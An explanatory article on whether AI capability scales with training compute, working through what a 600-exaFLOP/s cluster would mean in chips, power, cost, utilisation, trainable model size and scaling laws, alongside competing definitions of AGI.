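# Does AI capability scale simply with training compute, and what would a 600-exaflop cluster mean for reaching AGI?

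## What the compute-scaling claim says

The compute-scaling claim is that AI systems become more capable mainly because developers train them with more computing power, and that enough computing power will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The claim tends to come up when a company announces a bigger cluster, a collection of many thousands of AI chips that work on one job. A 600-exaFLOP/s cluster performs 600 billion billion arithmetic operations every second. The question of whether this is enough for AGI is ambiguous because people use "scaling" for at least three different claims and "AGI" for at least four different targets.

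### How training works, and what a flop is

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model is given a stretch of text from a huge dataset and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. A modern run repeats this process across trillions of tokens. The loss is the average size of the prediction errors, so a lower loss is better.

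The usual argument that scaling produces more than a good autocomplete rests on what a model must learn to reduce its prediction loss. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, describes this in bits per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs gets it to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that flips a coin between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. People doing the same prediction task get to around 0.7. Gwern argues that the remaining gap contains nearly everything we would want from a thinking machine, such as knowing whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can still talk.

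Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but may not do a job reliably, so developers add reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass certain tests. A checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training compute is the total arithmetic done in both stages.

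The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. FLOP counts work and FLOP/s measures speed, in the way that kilometres count distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. "Exaflop" gets used for both, which causes endless confusion. GPT-3, the model OpenAI announced in 2020, makes a handy worked example. Gwern gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

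3,640 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

A 600-exaFLOP/s cluster does 6 × 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, it would complete GPT-3's training in a little under nine minutes. The true time would be longer because no real cluster holds its full speed, and the 600 figure is based on coarser 8-bit arithmetic than OpenAI used in 2020. The amount of training a model receives also depends on how long the cluster runs, so a developer who runs it for a year does about fifty times as much work as one who runs it for a week.

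### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than language models, but two essays gave it its current form. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern several times. In chess, massive search on special hardware beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods that rely on what their designers know. He wrote that search and learning seemed to be the two methods that scale without limit.

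Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" makes a claim about which style of research wins over decades. It sets no threshold for human-level ability and does not say that any existing method would reach it. Researchers still had to invent self-play before they could apply large amounts of computation to it. Sutton has since expressed doubts that language models are a good example of the lesson.

Gwern's essay is more specific because by then Gwern had GPT-3's results to explain. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern had expected the returns to start tailing off at around 100 billion parameters, but they didn't. From this Gwern drew what the essay calls the strong scaling hypothesis: once researchers have an architecture that scales, they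 can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. A weak version, which Gwern attributed to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, holds that AGI needs the right algorithms, which researchers must invent piece by piece with the help of large amounts of compute.

The strong version of the claim requires an architecture that scales, and tasks and data rich enough that shallow tricks stop working, but people often repeat it without these conditions. Gwern also did not think text prediction was sufficient as it stood. In the essay, Gwern describes GPT as "Not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI, and imagines successors that learn from video and robotics and feed into a planning agent. Gwern also writes that scaling could have failed if the world didn't contain enough text, or if the models used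 their capacity on surface facts and never learned to reason. Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that these worries were mostly wrong, but still answered "I don't know" to the question of what abilities a further drop in loss would bring.

### Three claims under one name

The modest claim is that a training run with more compute will produce a better model than a smaller run of the same design, by an amount researchers can estimate beforehand.

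A stronger claim is that compute is the main cause of progress. The research group Epoch AI takes roughly this view in *Trends in AI* (2026), writing that the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale". Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all, because developers use more chips, better chips and longer training runs. But methods improved over the same years, so their effect is hard to separate from that of compute. Epoch AI's own capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives some reason for caution. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that write out long chains of working before they answer) appeared in September 2024. Models not trained to do this have gained 6 points a year. The change of method seems to have mattered a lot, but reasoning models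 also use more compute when they run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of method.

The strongest claim, that more compute alone is enough for AGI, does not follow from either of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of a model's remaining errors. Improvement would be perfectly predictable, but halving the errors would take between six and seven tenfold increases, or close to four million times the compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, that would take more than nine years. If AGI required removing 99% of the errors, no plausible cluster would be large enough.

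Whatever the rate of improvement, the strongest claim could also fail because some abilities might not improve with training compute at all. One candidate is the ability to learn a new job over weeks and months, as a person does. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, said in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025) that current systems are not very good at this. He suggested adding a store for new experiences, similar to episodic memory, and a process that gradually trains those experiences back into the model. Neither part is just a bigger model or more data. If so, a training run a thousand times larger might produce a system that is much better on its first day at a job but hasn't improved by its thirtieth.

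A believer in the strong hypothesis can reasonably reply that learning from examples in a prompt also seemed to need special machinery, yet that ability appeared with scale in GPT-3. Whether scale will also produce learning over months is an open empirical question. Legg doesn't regard this as a fundamental obstacle, but he thinks overcoming it will take more than scale.

### What would count as AGI

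OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system would have to outperform people, with little supervision, at more than half of the work that the economy pays for. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", and it is hard to see how anyone could test that.

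Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. The test for it has two stages. The system first attempts a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. A team of people then has a month or two, with full access to the system's internals, to look for any ordinary cognitive task that it fails. If they find none, it passes. Legg's examples of failures in December 2025 were simple tasks: judging which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is further away, or counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. Legg's next level, "full AGI", covers the whole span of human cognition, including that of people who invent new physics or write great symphonies.

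Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, sets the bar near that upper level. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and check whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed this test, so it tests for the extremes of human ability and is a poor guide to typical ability.

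In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. They rate a system on breadth (one kind of task, or a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills) and on depth, measured as a percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. The placements below come from their 2023 paper.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
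|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

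A general system is assigned a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues match Legg's definition to "Competent" and OpenAI's charter definition to "Exceptional", so the charter's seems harder to meet. This ranking is of limited use because the definitions allow different gaps in ability. A system that outperformed people at most paid work but sometimes miscounted lines in a diagram would satisfy the charter and fail Legg's test. A system with unremarkable abilities and no gaps would pass Legg's test but not satisfy the charter.

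DeepMind researchers, including Legg, have since proposed a way to measure those gaps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a system on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. Good tests are scarce for learning, where Legg saw a weakness, and for attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition.

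The definitions are loose enough that people disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that it arrived with the first large language models, because they were already general, if not very good. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman named no test when they declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

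### The argument in numbered steps

Sceptics have sometimes done the enthusiasts the favour of writing their argument out properly. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* does so, beginning with the premise "Loss scaling will continue". For a 600-exaFLOP/s cluster, the full argument needs five premises:

1. The cluster, over a run of some months, supplies a certain amount of training compute.
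2. More training compute lowers a model's loss.
3. Lower loss brings greater ability.
4. Enough ability of that kind is AGI.
5. Nothing else is missing.

Calculating the amount of training takes mostly arithmetic and some facts about chips. Researchers can measure how training affects loss, and they have fitted formulas to this effect, called scaling laws. Inferring ability from loss is much less reliable, because loss is an average over all text, and most text is easy to predict. In Gwern's pronoun example, a mistake that any reader would spot barely changes the average. A tiny fall in loss could therefore reflect a large gain in ability, but a model could also lower its loss by a fair amount by memorising more facts.

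Even if more compute lowers loss and lower loss makes a model more capable, it doesn't follow that this particular cluster would produce AGI. That conclusion also requires knowing how much more capable models must become to count as AGI, which depends on the definition chosen, and how much of that gap one training run would close.

The last premise is the hardest to establish because it is a claim that no unknown obstacle exists, and no experiment short of building AGI could confirm that. The strong and weak scaling hypotheses also differ on this premise. If it is false, a 600-exaFLOP/s cluster could still matter a great deal for AGI, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms as well as to scale up existing ones. The results of that research would be much harder to forecast from a scaling curve than those of a single giant training run.

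## What a 600-exaflop cluster is and how large a model it can train

How much training compute a cluster supplies is mostly a matter of arithmetic, but "600 exaflops" is too ambiguous a starting point. The same cluster of 120,000 Nvidia GB200 chips has a top speed of 300, 600 or 1,200 exaFLOP/s, depending on the number format. The 1,200 becomes 2,400, also correctly, if you include the multiplications by zero that the chips can skip, as Nvidia does in its specifications.

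### Number formats and sparsity

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A 16-bit number can have at most 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Using fewer bits allows smaller circuits and means less data to move, so the chip can do more operations per second. On the GB200, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the GB200's peak speed as 2,500 teraFLOP/s in BF16 (a 16-bit format), 5,000 in FP8 (8 bits) and 10,000 in FP4 (4 bits), where one teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second.

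Scientific supercomputers mostly work in 64 bits, because small rounding errors can build up over a long physical simulation and ruin the result. The GB200 is far slower at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's specifications imply 40 teraFLOP/s per chip, so a cluster that an AI company calls 600 exaflops would reach 4.8 exaflops at that precision. Companies sometimes mix the two measures in public. In 2025 Google announced that a full pod of its Ironwood chips had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that Google was comparing Ironwood's 8-bit speed with El Capitan's 64-bit speed.

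Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers because no single parameter has to be exact and many of the rounding errors cancel out. Engineers still use 16 or 32 bits for the steps that are sensitive to rounding, but they have no agreed format for the rest. Entrants in MLPerf, an industry speed test run by the consortium MLCommons, describe several mixtures of BF16 and FP8 in the *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*. AMD and Nvidia also mention 4-bit formats.

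The convention about zeros is called sparsity. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. If two numbers in every group of four are zero, Nvidia's chips can skip them, which Nvidia says doubles the speed of the operation. Ordinary matrices are dense, meaning that few of their entries are zero, so they don't get this speedup. Nvidia lists an FP8 speed of 3,958 teraFLOP/s for the H100, its main AI chip before the GB200, but notes in a datasheet footnote that this figure assumes sparsity and that the speed is half as high without it.

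Pretraining normally uses dense matrices, so the lower figure applies here. Nvidia now seems to accept this, since it labels the training speeds of Rubin, its newest generation, as dense and only the 4-bit inference speed as sparse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) uses the same convention for whole machines, adding up the advertised non-sparse peaks of all the chips in a stated format.

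Ten of the systems described in Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* would apparently make a 600-exaflop cluster, but the headline figure can hardly be for dense 8-bit arithmetic. Each system has 40 racks. A rack of 72 Rubin chips does 1.26 exaFLOP/s in dense FP8, so even 40 racks full of them would reach only about 50 exaFLOP/s. In sparse 4-bit arithmetic, 17 such racks would be enough to reach 60.

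### Chips, power and cost

For training, the most sensible reading of "600 exaflops" is dense FP8 compute. The number of chips is then 6 × 10^20 FLOP per second divided by the peak dense FP8 speed of one chip.

| Chip | Dense FP8 peak (teraFLOP/s) | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 303,000 | 440 MW |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 | 130,000 | 140 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 | 5,000 | 120,000 | 250 MW |
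| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 34,000 | 86 MW |

The Ironwood speed comes from slides that Google (2025) showed at the Hot Chips conference. "GB200" is ambiguous because Nvidia also uses the name for a board that carries two of these chips and a conventional processor. Counting boards instead of chips introduces another factor-of-two error.

A 600-exaflop cluster would need 60,000 GB200s if the figure refers to dense FP4, and 240,000 if it refers to BF16. The gap is wider for Rubin because Nvidia has put most of the improvement into lower-precision formats. A Rubin chip does 35,000 teraFLOP/s in dense FP4 but only 4,000 in BF16, so the cluster could need anywhere from 17,000 to 150,000 chips. A buyer who planned to train in BF16 and mistook an FP4 figure for a BF16 one would get a machine at most a quarter as fast as expected.

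The power column mixes several kinds of estimate. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,453 watts for each one to include its share of the servers' other processors, memory and networking. It allows 2,090 watts for a GB200. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, according to Epoch AI, so the GB200 version would need 300–375 megawatts for the whole site. The Ironwood figure scales up the 10 megawatts that ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) gives for a pod of 9,216 chips. The Rubin figure comes from Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips and 700 exaFLOP/s of dense FP8, which is a vendor's specification and may prove optimistic. Even so, newer chips clearly provide more compute per watt. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer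 in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Its 200,000 Nvidia chips supplied about 400 exaFLOP/s in FP8, and a GB200 cluster would supply 50% more from roughly the same power.

The 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts the full cost of a GB200 installation, including buildings and networking, at about $4 million per 72-chip rack, or $55,000 per chip. At that price, 120,000 chips cost $6.6 billion. The essay estimates about $45,000 per chip for the H100, so the H100 version of the cluster would cost nearly $14 billion. These are an outsider's estimates, but they are in line with the $7 billion that Pilz and colleagues give for the hardware in Colossus. The sum is large but not exceptional by 2026 standards. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

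Most labs rent their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95 per hour in 2024 for the computing power of one H100. At that rate, renting the whole cluster for a hundred days would cost about $1.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, but rents also depend on how many labs are competing for the same chips.

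### Where the cluster would rank

To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts each one into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same 8-bit peak. The cluster comes to 303,000 on this scale whichever chips it contains. The five largest sites by computing capacity in Epoch AI's data are:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power of computing equipment | 600-exaFLOP/s cluster as a share |
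|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 21% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 30% |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 37% |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 39% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 39% |

New Carlisle would rank ahead of Abilene by power, but Amazon fills the site with its own Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's recent ones. Gigawatts, the unit in most announcements, are therefore a poor guide to how much training a site can do.

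These figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the chip estimate for Colossus 2 is off by the same factor, the 600-exaflop cluster could amount to anywhere from a seventh to a little over a quarter of Colossus 2.

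A 600-exaFLOP/s cluster would have been the largest in the world not long ago. The largest site reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The cluster would still be large for most countries. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so it is about a third the size of this cluster.

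### From speed to a training run

The compute in a training run is the product of three numbers:

training compute = peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the cluster's peak speed that goes into useful training work. At full speed, the cluster would do 6 × 10^20 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). Real runs fall well short of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

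The best public measurement on recent hardware comes from Nvidia, which pretrained a model with the design of DeepSeek-V3, a large open Chinese model, on its GB300 chips. Each chip sustained 1,648 teraFLOP/s. The GB300 is an upgraded GB200, and the specifications from Nvidia give it the same FP8 speed, a dense peak of 5,000. That makes the utilisation about 33%. Nvidia doesn't state which number format it used, and against the chip's dense FP4 peak the same result would be only 11%. With 120,000 chips running at the measured speed:

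120,000 × 1.648 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP

With earlier hardware and software, a cluster with the same FP8 rating would have delivered little more than a third of this compute. Nvidia's previous result for the same model, on GB200s, was 606 teraFLOP/s per chip, which would have produced 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP across the cluster in 100 days. Better software accounts for a large part of the gain. On the GB300 alone, Nvidia's engineers raised the speed by half in six months without changing the hardware or, therefore, the cluster's 600-exaflop rating.

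The record used 256 chips. A run on 120,000 would use almost 470 times as many, and each chip would probably do less work.

One is communication between chips. A cluster trains a single model by giving different batches of text to different groups of chips. At the end of each step, all the groups combine their adjustments to the parameters, so one slow link can delay the entire cluster. DeepSeek-V3 requires further communication because it is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks, or experts, in each layer. The experts sit on different chips, so every token has to travel to its experts and back at every such layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Connections within a rack of 72 chips are very fast, but those between racks are many times slower.

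The efficiency lost by adding chips varies between tests. Nvidia kept 98.5% of the speed per chip when it went from 256 to 1,024 chips. In the MLPerf benchmark, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to a set quality in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. CoreWeave calls this near-linear, but perfectly linear scaling would have cut the largest run to 1.39 minutes, so each chip contributed about 31% less than in the smallest run. That probably overstates the loss in a real training run, because fixed overhead takes up a larger share of a two-minute run, and reaching a fixed target with more chips often means using larger, less efficient batches. Still, 8,192 chips was the largest entry on this generation of hardware, and the 600-exaFLOP/s cluster has 15 times as many.

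Failures also become a bigger problem as clusters grow. If each chip or something attached to it broke once every five years (an invented but plausible figure), a group of 256 chips would run for about a week between failures, but a cluster of 120,000 would have one about every 22 minutes. Each time, the engineers' software has to isolate the fault, bring in a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the model, and any training since that copy is lost. This would happen thousands of times in a 100-day run, but a two-minute benchmark is too short to reveal the problem.

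Power supply is also a problem. All the chips calculate together and then pause together to communicate, so the site's demand can jump by megawatts within milliseconds. Google's slides describe such swings in large pretraining runs, along with features in Ironwood to smooth them out. Some companies are also spreading clusters over several sites because one site can't get enough electricity, though this puts more distance between the chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect such sites.

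Forecasters therefore use a range for utilisation. *Slowdown After 2028* assumes 40%, while Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of Epoch AI assume 15–35% for pretraining, on chips with slower connections. At those rates, this cluster would deliver between 0.8 and 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. GPT-4, which OpenAI pretrained in 2022, offers a rough check. According to the essay, it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP on around 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with a combined 16-bit peak of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the run lasted 90 to 100 days, which implies a utilisation of about a third. These are all outside estimates that may share assumptions, so they are only weak evidence that a third is achievable with tens of thousands of chips.

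At Nvidia's measured speed, the cluster would repeat earlier training runs in the following times:

| Run | Training compute | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 26 minutes |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |
| The 100-day run | about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 100 days |

The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, which SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI released in July 2025. The 100-day run on the cluster would use 85 times as much compute as GPT-4's training run, but only 3.4 times as much as Grok 4's. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 3.4 in about nine months, so on compute alone the cluster would be the next step in the existing trend.

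A lab could leave the cluster running for longer, but this helps only up to a point. If the run has to finish by a fixed date, a longer run must start earlier, with older chips and methods. When chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^g each year, a run of L years provides effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve 1.35-fold a year for a given price and methods about threefold, a combined factor of 4.05. That makes g about 1.4 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% range is about 6 to 14 months, mainly because the rate at which methods improve is uncertain. On this cluster, an 8.6-month run would come to 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

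### How large a model that would train

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can spend it on a larger model or on more text. The usual approximation for the trade-off is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how the error depends on each parameter and on each layer's inputs. Each of those calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, such as comparing tokens with one another in a long text, but it works well. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, it gives 300 billion tokens, which is the number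 OpenAI reported.

For a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter, a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that researchers found by fitting scaling laws. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², and therefore

N = √(1.7 × 10^27 / 120) ≈ 3.8 × 10^12

The cluster could train a model with about 3.8 trillion parameters on 75 trillion tokens. Model size grows only with the square root of compute, so 85 times the compute of GPT-4 would train a model about nine times as large on nine times as much text. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the utilisation estimate. If utilisation were half as high, the model would be only 29% smaller.

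Few frontier developers would build a dense model of that size today. Nvidia says frontier pretraining has converged on mixtures of experts, in which only the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through, count towards N. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so training it takes roughly as much compute per token as training a dense model of 37 billion. (People also call such models "sparse", which is unrelated to the sparsity in chip specifications.) Mixtures of experts also train best with more tokens per active parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a January 2025 study which found that a mixture with one parameter in 8 active needs about three times as many as a dense model, and one with 1 in 32 active about six times as many. Starting from 20 tokens per parameter for a dense model, that gives about 60 and 120.

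| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 3.8 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 75 trillion |
| Mixture, 1 in 8 active | 60 | 2.2 trillion | 17 trillion | 131 trillion |
| Mixture, 1 in 32 active | 120 | 1.5 trillion | 49 trillion | 185 trillion |

All three designs use the same 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The mixtures have fewer active parameters, so they take less compute to run, but they need far more text and memory. In 8-bit numbers, each trillion parameters takes up a terabyte. The dense model's parameters would fit easily in one GB200 rack, which has 13.4 terabytes, although training needs several times more memory than the parameters alone. The 17-trillion-parameter mixture would barely fit in a GB300 rack, which has 20 terabytes. The 49-trillion-parameter mixture would need at least three racks, and tokens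 would have to cross the slower links between them to reach their experts. A lab might well accept a smaller model to avoid that.

According to the formula, these sizes give the lowest loss for a given training budget. Labs also care about the cost of running the model for users, so they tend to train a smaller model on more text. They can't take this very far with a budget this large. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would have to be trained on 7,700 trillion tokens to use up the compute, about a hundred times as many as the dense model in the table. Nvidia's example workload for Rubin, a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 100 trillion tokens in a month, is probably closer to what a developer would want from such a machine.

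All these figures also assume that the whole 100 days go to pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently because most of the time goes to generating attempts one token at a time. If half of the 100 days went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total would drop from 1.7 × 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Why a lab seldom gives the whole cluster to one run

A 100-day training run on all 120,000 chips would leave none for the lab's other work, and the final training run is normally a small part of a lab's spending on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They used an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024, and had better data for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public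 in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP behind each released model, converted it into dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices, and divided by the company's R&D compute spending.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

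The rest paid for small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its training compute went to one video model whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of models, the share falls to 12.2%. These shares are measured in dollars. Experiments waste more chip time than a well-tuned final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money.

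Labs spend so much on experiments because mistakes in a big run are expensive. A flaw in the data mixture or the network design might cost a few thousand dollars to discover in a small model, but could waste more than a billion in this cluster's 100-day run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argued on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long run. Better methods found through experiments also make every later run more productive.

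The same competition for chips exists at the largest sites. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, so none of them can use all 1.5 million of its H100-equivalents for a single run. Labs also don't use all of their capacity for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to serving users.

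This would severely limit a lab that had only the 600-exaFLOP/s cluster. If the lab served no users and divided its research time as OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, final training runs would get about 35 days a year. That comes to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than the compute used to train Grok 4.

By contrast, a lab as large as OpenAI could, by the end of 2025, devote a cluster of this size to one run for 100 days and still have about nine-tenths of its research compute for everything else. Half of 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000, and 9.6% of that is about 84,000, averaged over a year. Concentrated into 100 days, the same chip time would occupy about 305,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the size of this cluster. The match gives a fair idea of scale, but its closeness is partly luck, because the inputs come from different years and the 9.6% covers every model OpenAI released,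 not just the largest.

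## Does more training compute reliably lower prediction error?

Within the range researchers have tested, more training compute very reliably lowers a model's prediction error, and a short formula describes how the gains shrink. But a 100-day run on the 600-exaFLOP/s cluster would use about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, far outside that range, and would probably need more text than any developer has disclosed using.

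### How researchers measure a scaling law

A lab that can afford only one giant training run predicts its loss from smaller runs. Researchers train dozens or hundreds of small models, record the final loss of each, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the size of the giant run. The loss for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30.

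*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how prediction error, or loss, changes with training compute in Transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law, falling by the same percentage each time compute grew by the same factor. With compute used as efficiently as possible, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so ten times the compute cut the loss by 11%. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed 40-fold.

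A pure power law must eventually fail, because it implies that loss falls towards zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their own results conflict at large scales. Their recipe for efficient training uses so little text that, beyond some amount of compute, the predicted loss is lower than that much text allows. They estimated that this happens at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4's training run used more than 20 times that much compute.

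### Why two laws disagreed about model size

Under Kaplan's law, a lab with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. For the 100-day run, Kaplan's law would give well over 100 trillion parameters and one or two trillion tokens. Equal scaling, at 20 tokens per parameter, gives 3.8 trillion parameters and 75 trillion tokens.

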